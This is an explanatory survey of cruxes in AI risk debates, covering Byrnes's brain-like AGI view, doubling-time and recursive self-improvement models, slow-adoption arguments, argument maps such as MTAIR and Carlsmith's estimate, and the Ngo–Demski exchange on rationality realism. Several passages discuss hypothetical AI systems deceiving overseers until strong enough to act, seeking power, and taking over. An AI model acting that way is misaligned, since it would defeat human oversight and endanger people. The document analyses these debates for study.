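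Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, a type of system that nobody has invented yet and that would use the same learning methods as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he compares it to MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and chose its moves by search. He then asks why an AI system produced an output that formed part of a skilful plan. For an LLM, he says, the answer is 99% that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances, while for brain-like AGI it is 99% that the output belongs to an explicit plan that the system is pursuing because of its past and present rewards.

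Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that people who queue get ice cream, but gains no new reason to want ice cream or to care about Ahmed. Most people also pick up some sense of what is normal or kind, because they have an innate drive to fit in. Pretraining, in which an LLM learns to predict human text, turns observations of people directly into behaviour, so the model picks up their niceness along with their skills. Brain-like AGI would learn about people as the observer without social instincts does. Byrnes expects it to treat them as mechanisms to exploit unless its designers write a reward function that makes it value kindness for its own sake, and nobody knows how to write one.

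This lets Byrnes agree with optimists about the LLMs of the time but disagree about the future. He thinks that much more of the niceness produced by pretraining is lasting than would turn into betrayal given the chance. Training on human ratings removes rude and incoherent behaviour but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays the same. Training that rewards success on checkable tasks, such as getting a proof right, worsens the ratio because it selects for whatever works. He doesn't know whether better training environments could prevent this.

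The 99% figure has its own hidden crux, which is how to measure improvement. Byrnes supports the figure with a partly invented example of a difficult proof, which an untrained model has a 10^-50 chance of writing. Pretraining raises this chance to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and training on checkable tasks to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement. But a model that succeeds three times in ten is very useful to a mathematician, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is not. Two people could therefore accept all four numbers and still disagree about whether the system gets its ability from imitation or from reward. Byrnes adds that his rule of thumb might stop holding if developers greatly scaled up training on checkable tasks, and that people should then worry more about LLMs too.

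Byrnes's diagnosis explains why a well-behaved LLM hardly reassures him, but it can't show that he is right about what comes next. His main evidence for a better learning method is that human brains exist. One basic design, compact enough for the genome to encode, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. This shows that such a method is possible, but not that researchers will find it before LLMs reach the same level. Byrnes believes LLMs will never reach that level, but he doesn't argue for this in these posts.

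### One intelligence or many

Oldenburg and colleagues trace a related disagreement to what people think intelligence is. Intelligence realists believe that it is a single capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that it makes sense to rank humans, animals and machines by how much of it they have. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its environment, with no common scale. Few researchers state either position, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer them from choices such as whether someone combines scores from different fields into one ranking. (An older dispute, over "realism about rationality", asks something similar about theories of rational thought.)

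Realists, who think intelligence is one thing, see larger models improve on many tasks at once and conclude that the models are approaching general intelligence. Pluralists, who think it is many things, conclude that developers have become good at improving scores on their own tests. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists see a missing component that more training may supply, while pluralists see a deep mismatch between human and machine cognition. Realists also think a system could exceed people at everything and pursue a unified goal across every field. Pluralists expect the dangers to vary with where people use each system.

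Oldenburg and colleagues use two papers as their main example of opposite readings of the same data. A 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, while a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards such intelligence. Mitchell was writing about earlier, weaker systems, so the two papers can't show that researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same result. The classification comes from reading the literature, and no survey has tested how well it predicts researchers' beliefs about risk.

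Byrnes believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which is a realist position, and fears a single agent that outdoes people at everything. But he also thinks LLMs lack this core and won't gain it from more scale, which sounds like what a pluralist says about them. So to know what a realist expects from larger language models, you also need to know whether they think these models have that core.

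### How long each doubling takes

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often depend on an unstated number, the ratio of each capability doubling time to the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the ratio is 0.7. The doubling times are then 12, 8.4, 5.9 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. If the ratio is instead 1.1, ten doublings take about 191 months, or nearly 16 years.

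| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth | Time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 39 months | 15 days | at most 40 months |
| 0.9 times as long | 78 months | 4.6 months | at most 120 months |
| Equally long | 120 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 1.1 times as long | 191 months | 28 months | no limit |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand in every row. The first year is the same at every ratio, so it can't show which one is right. The second doubling ends 20.4 months after the start at a ratio of 0.7 and 25.2 months after it at 1.1, a gap that a noisy measure of capability could hide. But the last five doublings take under six months at 0.7 and almost ten years at 1.1. Someone who plans to align each model with the help of the previous one, and to learn from mistakes along the way, is probably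 assuming a ratio near or above 1.

The ratio depends on how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this feedback with elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power training needs to reach a given level of capability. If a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself. If it speeds them up by less than 1%, growth gradually slows unless people add more resources.

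In the simplest version, A grows at the rate kA^E, where E is the total elasticity, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, E is about 1.51, and if it takes 1.1 times as long, E is about 0.86. Economists who have studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors put E well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find E below 1 when they leave out the work that AI systems do on AI research. That work adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Someone who expects AI to follow the pattern of other industries assumes that this loop will stay weak.

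### What is known about the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough by checking whether the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. The second is how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 in their units. The third is how much research effort rises with each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

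There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with a model that scores 16 points lower, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, that would be about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

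The conclusion is sensitive to the figure for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, some for pretraining alone and some for the whole process of building a model. These estimates give different thresholds when put into their formula with everything else unchanged.

| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Research effort that each ECI point must add |
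|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 3 (the value they chose) | 15% |
| 3.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

At a tenfold yearly gain, 9% a point would be enough. But technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only 4.4% a point, below every threshold in the table. An average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity went from double to quadruple over the last four points, the current figure would be about 19% a point, above every threshold. The evidence now public is consistent with either answer.

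In a note published by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" (METR, 2026). They write that the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several signs show AI systems doing more of the research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, pointed to an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in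 late August. He guessed that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending on this scale suggests that researchers find the systems worth using, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next improvement arrives.

Agents may also take the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Other parts of the process can then limit progress. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call this sort of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of good data, or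 of computing power for experiments, could also end a spurt. Some algorithmic advances work only at large scale, so researchers who found them quickly would still have to wait for bigger data centres.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, criticizes the wider family of models that includes this one. Many of them make growth proportional to a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the 40-month example. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. If growth is proportional to A × log(A), for instance, A grows faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

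He also argues that the models neglect generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps build. Growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If each doubling in the 0.7 example needs a new generation, and a generation takes at least a month, the first ten doublings take 39.7 months instead of 38.9. Later doublings come once a month, so growth no longer becomes infinite at 40 months. Ord's objection therefore matters a great deal for predictions of a singularity, but it makes little difference to how much warning people would get before a thousandfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the objection because they ask only whether growth speeds up, and they use "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case.

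Some of these differences are hard to see because people use the same term for different things. According to METR's note, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capabilities into AI development, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some for AI development without human help. Two researchers who agree about everything happening in the labs can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

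Byrnes thinks none of these measurements concern the system he is worried about. He expects that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research will take it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. He also guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would take about one consumer graphics card. The fast takeoff he expects needs no feedback loop, so a ratio above 1 for LLMs would not reassure him. People who expect gradual progress reply that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one, and that the huge investment in AI before AGI is what one would expect if they were right. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he can point to a few, arguably including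 nuclear chain reactions.

### From capability to power

Even a system whose capabilities doubled every few weeks would have to act in a world full of slower processes. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these slower processes will keep AI's effects gradual. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods, and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change. Electricity is one of their precedents. Factories gained little from replacing steam power with electric motors until decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power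 to change its surroundings, which they think people can limit even if capability keeps rising.

Recent evidence fits the claim about adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Slow adoption could also slow capabilities, because revenue from AI pays for more computing power. This effect is weaker while investors pay in advance, as they mostly do now.

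Progress in AI research could speed up even if economic output barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. Their ECI calibration represents both with a single number, an assumption that a pluralist about intelligence would reject. Someone who treats weak economic growth as proof that AI research isn't accelerating makes the same assumption.

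People who expect a fast transition often assume that much greater intelligence overcomes the obstacles to adoption. Byrnes describes three expectations about what happens when AI enters a new field such as industrial design. People who see AI as a normal technology expect humans to do a lot of work to fit the system to the job. Those who expect LLMs to become AGI think other AI systems will do this work. Byrnes thinks no one will have to do it, because a person who takes up industrial design can figure it out and a future AGI could do the same.

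The unstated question is what causes the delays. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total from ten years to a little over eight. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong if most of the world's delays are like those eight years, which are spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond or for other people to agree. Their opponents can accept the arithmetic but deny that the eight years are fixed. A much more intelligent system might predict trial results well enough to need fewer trials, or find a treatment that doesn't have to go through the same process. Past technologies give little guidance because none of them could look for ways around the obstacles to its own use.

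The argument from slow adoption also works better for forecasts of economic growth than for forecasts of catastrophe. Growth depends on thousands of industries, so the slow ones hold down the average. A system that sought power against people's wishes would need only one fast route. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool, but that delay would not stop such a system from breaking into its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have AI too and can use it to find the weaknesses in their own software first, but this requires hospitals and other slow-moving organizations to adopt the defences quickly.

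## Written maps of the points in dispute

People who disagree about several of these questions at once can easily lose track of which answer supports which conclusion. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps these connections in a diagram. The boxes contain hypotheses, most phrased as questions, along with arguments, catastrophe scenarios and research approaches. An arrow means that one box is evidence for or against another, not that it logically implies it. Some arrows are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer" with a short reason, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow if they disagree with its reason.

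One path starts at the box "Agentive AGI?", the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. Someone who answers yes has more reason to answer yes to "Inconspicuous failure?", the question of whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate. Such an agent might deceive its overseers until it was strong enough to act openly, and if they blocked one harmful plan, it might use the nearest one they had missed. A second yes is a reason for developers to seek something close to a mathematical proof of alignment.

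Someone who answers no to "Agentive AGI?" may expect many specialized systems that together can do everything an AGI could, an idea known as comprehensive AI services. Failures would then be easier to notice, and developers could correct course as they went. But this approach also depends on the answers to other boxes. "Broad basin for corrigibility?" is about whether a system that tries to help its overseer would also help to find and fix small errors in its own aims, so that they shrink instead of growing. Cottier and Shah point out that testing this by experiment requires plenty of room for trial and error, and therefore assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly. A reader who favoured correcting course but had never thought about the speed of progress could follow the arrows and discover that it is a hidden crux.

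The arrows also have unstated premises. One reader asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to a scenario in which AI systems outcompete humans economically. An author replied that after some months he couldn't be certain of the original reason, and suggested a new one. Another arrow might have made sense, but he left it out because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In Toulmin's terms, each arrow is a warrant, and the reason for drawing it is the warrant's backing.

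Two years later, another reader began rebuilding the diagram in software that could hold probabilities. This reader found no arrow from AI services to correcting course, but had expected one because better tools should help people correct course. Others noticed that the diagram had no box for how soon AGI would arrive or for whether AI developers would be careful by default. The author agreed that developers' caution was a crux.

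### Premises left off the map

Cottier and Shah also left out premises that they considered important but apparently uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. They gave four examples:

- **Orthogonality:** a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
- **Complexity of value:** no short description captures everything that people care about.
- **Goodhart's Curse:** a system that searches hard for whatever scores best on an imperfect measure of value tends to find cases where the measure is too generous.
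- **A catastrophe-sensitive setting:** people will use AI where its mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

Omitting these premises does no harm if everyone in a discussion accepts them to the same degree. But a premise that nobody in one group disputes is a likely place for a hidden crux between that group and outsiders. For example, pluralists about intelligence would probably object to the words "level of intelligence" in the usual statement of the orthogonality thesis before considering whether the thesis was true.

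Even within the group, people may weigh a shared premise differently. Cottier and Shah write that people who doubt the broad basin of corrigibility probably put more weight on threats based on Goodhart's Curse. Two researchers can also agree that human values are complex but disagree about how hard that makes it for a trained model to learn them.

What counts as uncontroversial also changes. Every route to disaster mapped in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) involved AI systems building more intelligent successors, so the map could not show disagreement about that step. Three years later, Cottier and Shah's map put the step in a box with a question mark.

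### From a diagram to a calculation

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to extend Cottier and Shah's diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, since these influence many later answers. It then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might grow, and whether training will produce mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. The last parts cover how safety research might change these answers and how people might lose control. The team built the model in Analytica, a program that lets users change one estimate and see the effect on everything that depends on it.

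The project planned to get the estimates from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the project's series, explains why this was difficult. When experts agree on the structure of a problem, a modeller can ask each of them for the same probabilities and average the answers. In alignment, experts disagree about the structure and sometimes about what the terms mean. Researchers who answer "will mesa-optimizers emerge?" may have different things in mind. People who have never worried about mesa-optimizers may be unable to answer usefully, which biases the result towards the views of those who have.

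The team began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. The interviewer gives an expert a set of cards with AI safety terms and asks the expert to group them, add any that are missing, and explain the reasoning. Comparing the groupings could show that two experts organize the subject differently even if they use the same vocabulary. This comes much closer to finding a background model than asking for a probability does. When the post appeared, the team had tried the method only internally and had not worked out how to summarize the results. The team also acknowledged that the conceptual map might prove more useful than any numbers.

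One reason such models are rare may be the work they require. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a student thesis on using language models to automate this work, estimates that formalizing one argument takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. The figure is rough because it is inferred from team reports and the complexity of the formal models.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a working model that MTAIR later produced. The detailed causal part of the model covers only one argument, from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, from the chance that people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation to the chance that a takeover would destroy humanity's potential. His result was about 5%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, asked other researchers to review the report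 and give their own six probabilities. The median of their results was 9.15%, but the results varied enormously.

A few reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. These missing totals may matter more than the median for finding hidden cruxes. The model can show how far two people differ on a step they both accept, but it can't represent the beliefs of someone who thinks the steps are wrong.

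The choice of steps also affects whether uncertainty makes the risk look higher or lower. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent events, and the best estimate for each is 50%, which gives 25%. Now suppose each 50% is the average of two equally likely figures, 10% and 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%, so the risk looks lower to someone who uses the median. If instead survival requires two such events, the mean chance of catastrophe is 75% and the median is 91%, so the same uncertainty makes the risk look higher. When the MTAIR team added a lot of this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimates, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changed.

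Anyone who bases a decision on expected outcomes should use the mean, which makes the apparent change in risk disappear. But people still disagree about which framing is right. Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, while others think people usually muddle through and many things would have to go wrong. The model assumes Carlsmith's view before anyone enters a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that people still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters.

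### Rating claims one by one

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of 43 claims explaining why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Two months later, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reported how eight members of that team rated each claim, with their comments but not their names. The team as a whole took the danger seriously, since the nine claims that drew the most agreement included that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training a system on an objective doesn't make the system pursue that objective.

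Four claims drew the most disagreement. One was that somebody must carry out a "pivotal act", a large task that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. The team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a small group has to end it with a single dramatic move. Another 16 claims divided the team, including these:

| Claim | A comment in its favour | A comment against it |
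|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Worldwide cooperation would be very difficult | Cooperation among Western labs might be enough |
| Weak AI systems can't solve the problem | They don't end the period of danger | They could help people cooperate |
| Developers can't produce or verify particular properties inside a system | Tools for examining networks are inadequate at present | Such tools could address this |
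| An AI's concepts will be utterly alien | True of a highly intelligent AI | Different minds probably find the same natural concepts |

The first two of these claims form a chain with two others that also divided the team. If the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI and weak systems are not enough, somebody needs a system powerful enough to stop everyone else, and its builders have to run it where it could kill everybody. Some respondents accepted a later claim only on the assumption that an earlier one was true. Someone who expects cooperation to work can therefore reject all four claims for that one reason, so counting the rejected claims exaggerates their disagreement with Yudkowsky.

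The team identified seven underlying questions. Three of them were whether cooperation is so hard that it would require powerful new technology from an AGI, whether capabilities will increase smoothly, and whether AI systems will be able to help with alignment before they become capable of advanced deception.

The team recognized a flaw in the ratings. People often agreed with a claim as worded but not with what Yudkowsky took it to imply about risk, so they gave it a middling score. One claim was that discovering that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger one that wouldn't. Four respondents commented that they mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would massively change the situation by transforming the debate inside and outside the labs. The team concluded that it should have asked for separate scores for the claim and its implications.

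A smaller problem was that some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original arguments while others rated summaries of one or two sentences. The published tables also sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow one person's answers across claims or check whether the same people took the same side each time. In a review about a year later, the author said no other group seemed to have repeated the exercise, and still hoped someone would run it with separate scores.

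### Finding assumptions in a text

A list of claims helps only with what the writer has put down. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), by Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, is a guide to finding unstated assumptions. Shimi borrowed the term "epistemological vigilance" from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and his colleagues. It means the habit of making explicit and questioning the assumptions behind theories and experiments. Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually rely on but that may fail in alignment. A reader can check an argument against each of them, for example the argument that a model is safe to release because it passed every safety test.

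| Assumption | What it means | A question about the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The problem has limits that people can estimate | Up to what level of ability do the tests work? |
| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Did they test the system that worries them, or a weaker one? |
| Iteration | They can safely fail and try again | If the tests missed something, could developers recover? |
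| Relaxed ergodicity | What a system could do now is a good guide to what it will do later | Will the model create situations that were too rare to test? |
| Closedness | Researchers can study the problem in isolation | Could the model make use of something outside the test? |
| Newtonian response | An intervention has straightforward effects | Does retraining after a failed test remove the fault or hide it? |

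*Disagreements about Alignment* describes a related method of Shimi's that starts from the text. The reader identifies how the author claims to produce knowledge, then lists where that could go wrong. Shimi applied it to alignment researcher John Wentworth's selection theorems, which are proofs that a given selection pressure in a given environment will produce agents with certain properties. A proof can be correct and still be a poor guide to AI if the environment is too idealized, or if the agents have the property "most of the time" only under an odd definition of "most".

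Shimi says readers only have to consider that each of the six assumptions might fail, not accept that any of them does. But Conjecture expected all six to fail by default, and the list is mainly useful for catching arguments that are too optimistic. Nearly all of Shimi's reasons for doubting the assumptions refer to systems that optimize the world very strongly, and people dispute whether AI systems will do this. A reader who wanted to check Yudkowsky's claims as carefully as his critics' would have to add to the list the assumption that AI systems will optimize this strongly.

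Once a reader has found an assumption, thought experiments can turn it into a question of degree. A questioner can ask whether a network with 10^n parameters could run a small company for a year without help, and repeat the question for each value of n. This is more precise than asking whether training could produce a dangerous planner, which is too vague to settle. If one person starts to answer yes at n = 11 and another at n = 14, they disagree by a factor of a thousand about the size of network required. The questioner can then change the task, or ask whether a network could do it without planning. Two people might agree about the size but disagree about the planning, which is another form of the dispute about learned habits.

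These experiments don't have to be feasible, as long as an ideal version would have a definite result. The wording still matters a lot. For example, the smallest network that could do a task may be much smaller than the smallest one that training would find, so two people can agree about the first size and disagree widely about the second.

### Whether maps change minds

A written map can show that two people who reject the same conclusion do so at different points, or that several apparent disagreements come from one. It is less good at showing what kind of disagreement they have, because an ordinary box with "yes" and "no" arrows looks the same whether they differ over a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates about AI risk, separates these four kinds. New evidence can gradually settle a forecast, and research can narrow a dispute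 about causes, but people have to translate or negotiate when they differ over definitions or values.

Some doubts are about a whole argument and don't belong in any one box on a map. A reader may find no mistake in Carlsmith's six steps and still distrust the result, because long abstract arguments about the future have often turned out wrong. MTAIR's working model lets users give weight to such general considerations, but the weight is a number they choose. Two people who choose different weights still need to discuss why they trust these arguments to different degrees.

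None of these projects measured whether people changed their minds after using a map. The MTAIR team's best evidence that models can help people agree comes from a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. By the team's account, 22 organizations had been at an impasse for decades, and after modellers introduced a shared model, 20 of them agreed on a plan that California then wrote into law. That account comes from advocates of the method, and there was no comparable group that negotiated without a model. The organizations were also choosing among practical options for existing platforms, whereas people arguing about AGI can't inspect the system in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closest to directly testing whether discussing cruxes changes the views of people who disagree about AI risk. It used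 structured discussion and forecasts.

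## Recorded attempts to find the crux in conversation

In conversation, one person can propose a crux and the other can reject it, correct it or offer a different one. People who argue about alignment have published several such conversations, some as full transcripts and some as summaries by one or both parties.

A recorded conversation can show that two people found a crux they both accept, or that someone relied on an assumption they hadn't noticed, but it can't show how often this happens. Suppose 100 pairs of researchers talk and half find a shared crux. If 20 of the successful pairs publish and only five of the others do, readers will see a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The speakers also know they will have an audience. Usually the only people who judge whether a proposed crux was the real one are the speakers themselves and readers who already know each speaker's side.

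### Realism about rationality

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Other alignment researchers often doubted that this would make real AI systems safer. In 2018 Richard Ngo, one of the doubters, proposed that the dispute depended on an unstated belief he called realism about rationality.

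Ngo explained realism about rationality with two scientific concepts. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and environment. A realist about rationality thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum. Such a person will find it natural to think that an ideal decision theory exists, that an AGI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they do no visible harm. Ngo didn't claim that all these ideas were false. He wanted a name for the mindset because people find it hard to notice the assumptions in their own worldview.

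Ngo's idea of "realism about rationality" came out of a conversation about morality. He had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine to accept some contradictions between them. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. He had trouble working out what he meant at the time, and only later described the difference as his friend being a realist about rationality when he wasn't.

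Some readers found the label useful straight away. One said it named a common crux between them and people at MIRI, and that using it was much easier than having another endless debate that never changed their mind.

### A diagnosis that its subject rejected

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, later reviewed Ngo's proposal and called it a straw man. He said realism about rationality wasn't his crux, and that people who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he didn't see why the difference should matter much. Nobody can write down an organism's fitness function, but fitness is central to the theory of evolution. In his analogy, MIRI was telling biologists who had never heard of evolution that they should want to discover it.

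Rohin Shah, co-author of the 2019 map of hypotheses, tried to work out what Demski believed instead. He thought MIRI's choice of research implied three beliefs: that people can learn more about how ideal agents reason, that this will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed with the first, somewhat agreed with the second and rejected the third. The best argument he knew for the whole position was realism about rationality. He also suggested that Demski might think present ways of building AI were so likely to end in disaster that even an unlikely alternative was worth trying. Demski said this came closest to his view. He was also pessimistic about getting the theory in time, but even more pessimistic about managing without it.

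This could explain the difference without any disagreement about rationality. Suppose a researcher who works on theory does one unit of good, while a researcher who works on present methods does three units if those methods can be made safe and none if they can't. Someone who gives the methods a 60% chance expects 1.8 units of good from work on them and prefers it to theory, while someone who gives them a 10% chance expects 0.3 units and prefers theory. Both value theory equally, so the crux is how likely the present methods are to work.

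### Looking for a better version

Shah then proposed a narrower crux, which was whether any theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build many layers of ideas on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on the answer without thinking about the circuits that compute it. Layers this reliable can be stacked very high, and nobody could explain how a search engine works in terms of logic gates alone. Shah argued that imprecise theories can guide people one level up. For example, knowing that bacteria evolve gives doctors a reason not to overuse antibiotics. But he thought it was very hard to go two or more levels up with such a theory, and that real AGI systems would be at those levels.

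Suppose each level adds five independent requirements. If each requirement has a 98% chance of holding, all five in a one-level structure hold about 90% of the time, and all 15 in a three-level structure hold about 74% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the figures are about 33% and 3.5%.

Demski liked this version and agreed that it was a crux. He said he might respond to the substance later. Shah discussed a related claim, that there is a theory of rationality comparable to the theory of evolution. He first called it a crux between himself and Demski, then retracted that. He wrote that changing his mind about the claim would be a significant update, but it wouldn't change his view on whether extra work of MIRI's kind was more valuable than the alternatives.

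Daniel Filan, who didn't work at MIRI, did believe in a form of realism. He expected a theory of reasoners with limited computing power to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He listed what would change if he learned he was wrong, which is close to the fourth step of the double-crux method. For example, he would be more interested in experiments on neural networks and less interested in learning theory and probabilistic forecasting.

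Demski asked why it should matter so much whether rationality was like electromagnetism or like fitness. Filan had been imagining a much vaguer alternative, in which theories of rationality would be only as precise as theories of liberalism, or as explanations of why the industrial revolution happened in England. Demski didn't believe this, but he agreed that it would make a big difference if it were true. His original denial therefore depended partly on Ngo's choice of example, because he saw little at stake in whether rationality was like momentum or like fitness.

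Filan was also uneasy about how the discussion had treated him. He had begun by saying that he fell into a certain pattern of thinking, and others then asked him what it was a crux for, until he seemed to be defending a proposition. By the end he found the term "rationality realism" so vague that he described himself as an anti-realist about it.

### When the other side says no

A diagnosis like Ngo's can fit everything the other side does and still be wrong. Ngo had described a mindset he saw in the rationality community. Shah, going mainly by the research that Demski and MIRI did, thought this mindset was the best argument for their position. But low hopes for present methods would lead to the same choice of research. Demski accepted this alternative, which explained his behaviour at least as well, and he knew his own reasons better than Ngo or Shah did.

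But Demski's denial doesn't refute the diagnosis either. People can rely on an assumption without noticing it, or reject a description of it because of the wording. Treating the denial as a sign of how deeply someone holds the assumption would be a mistake, since then no answer could count against the diagnosis. A better test is what people do when they change their minds.

Years later, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He even thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he also praised a group for taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered. If realism was a crux for him, his view of theoretical research should have moved in this direction. His change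 of view doesn't show whether realism was a crux for Demski.

### What the dispute was about

Before that change of mind, Ngo had responded to Demski's review by restating the disagreement. He admitted that he had been unclear about what it meant for a concept to be "real". He wrote that fitness is a good concept but perfect fitness is not, because the idea stops making sense in extreme cases, such as organisms with arbitrarily many children. He suspected that the same was true of perfect rationality. In 2020 he summarized the core disagreement as how much we can learn about the AGIs people are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

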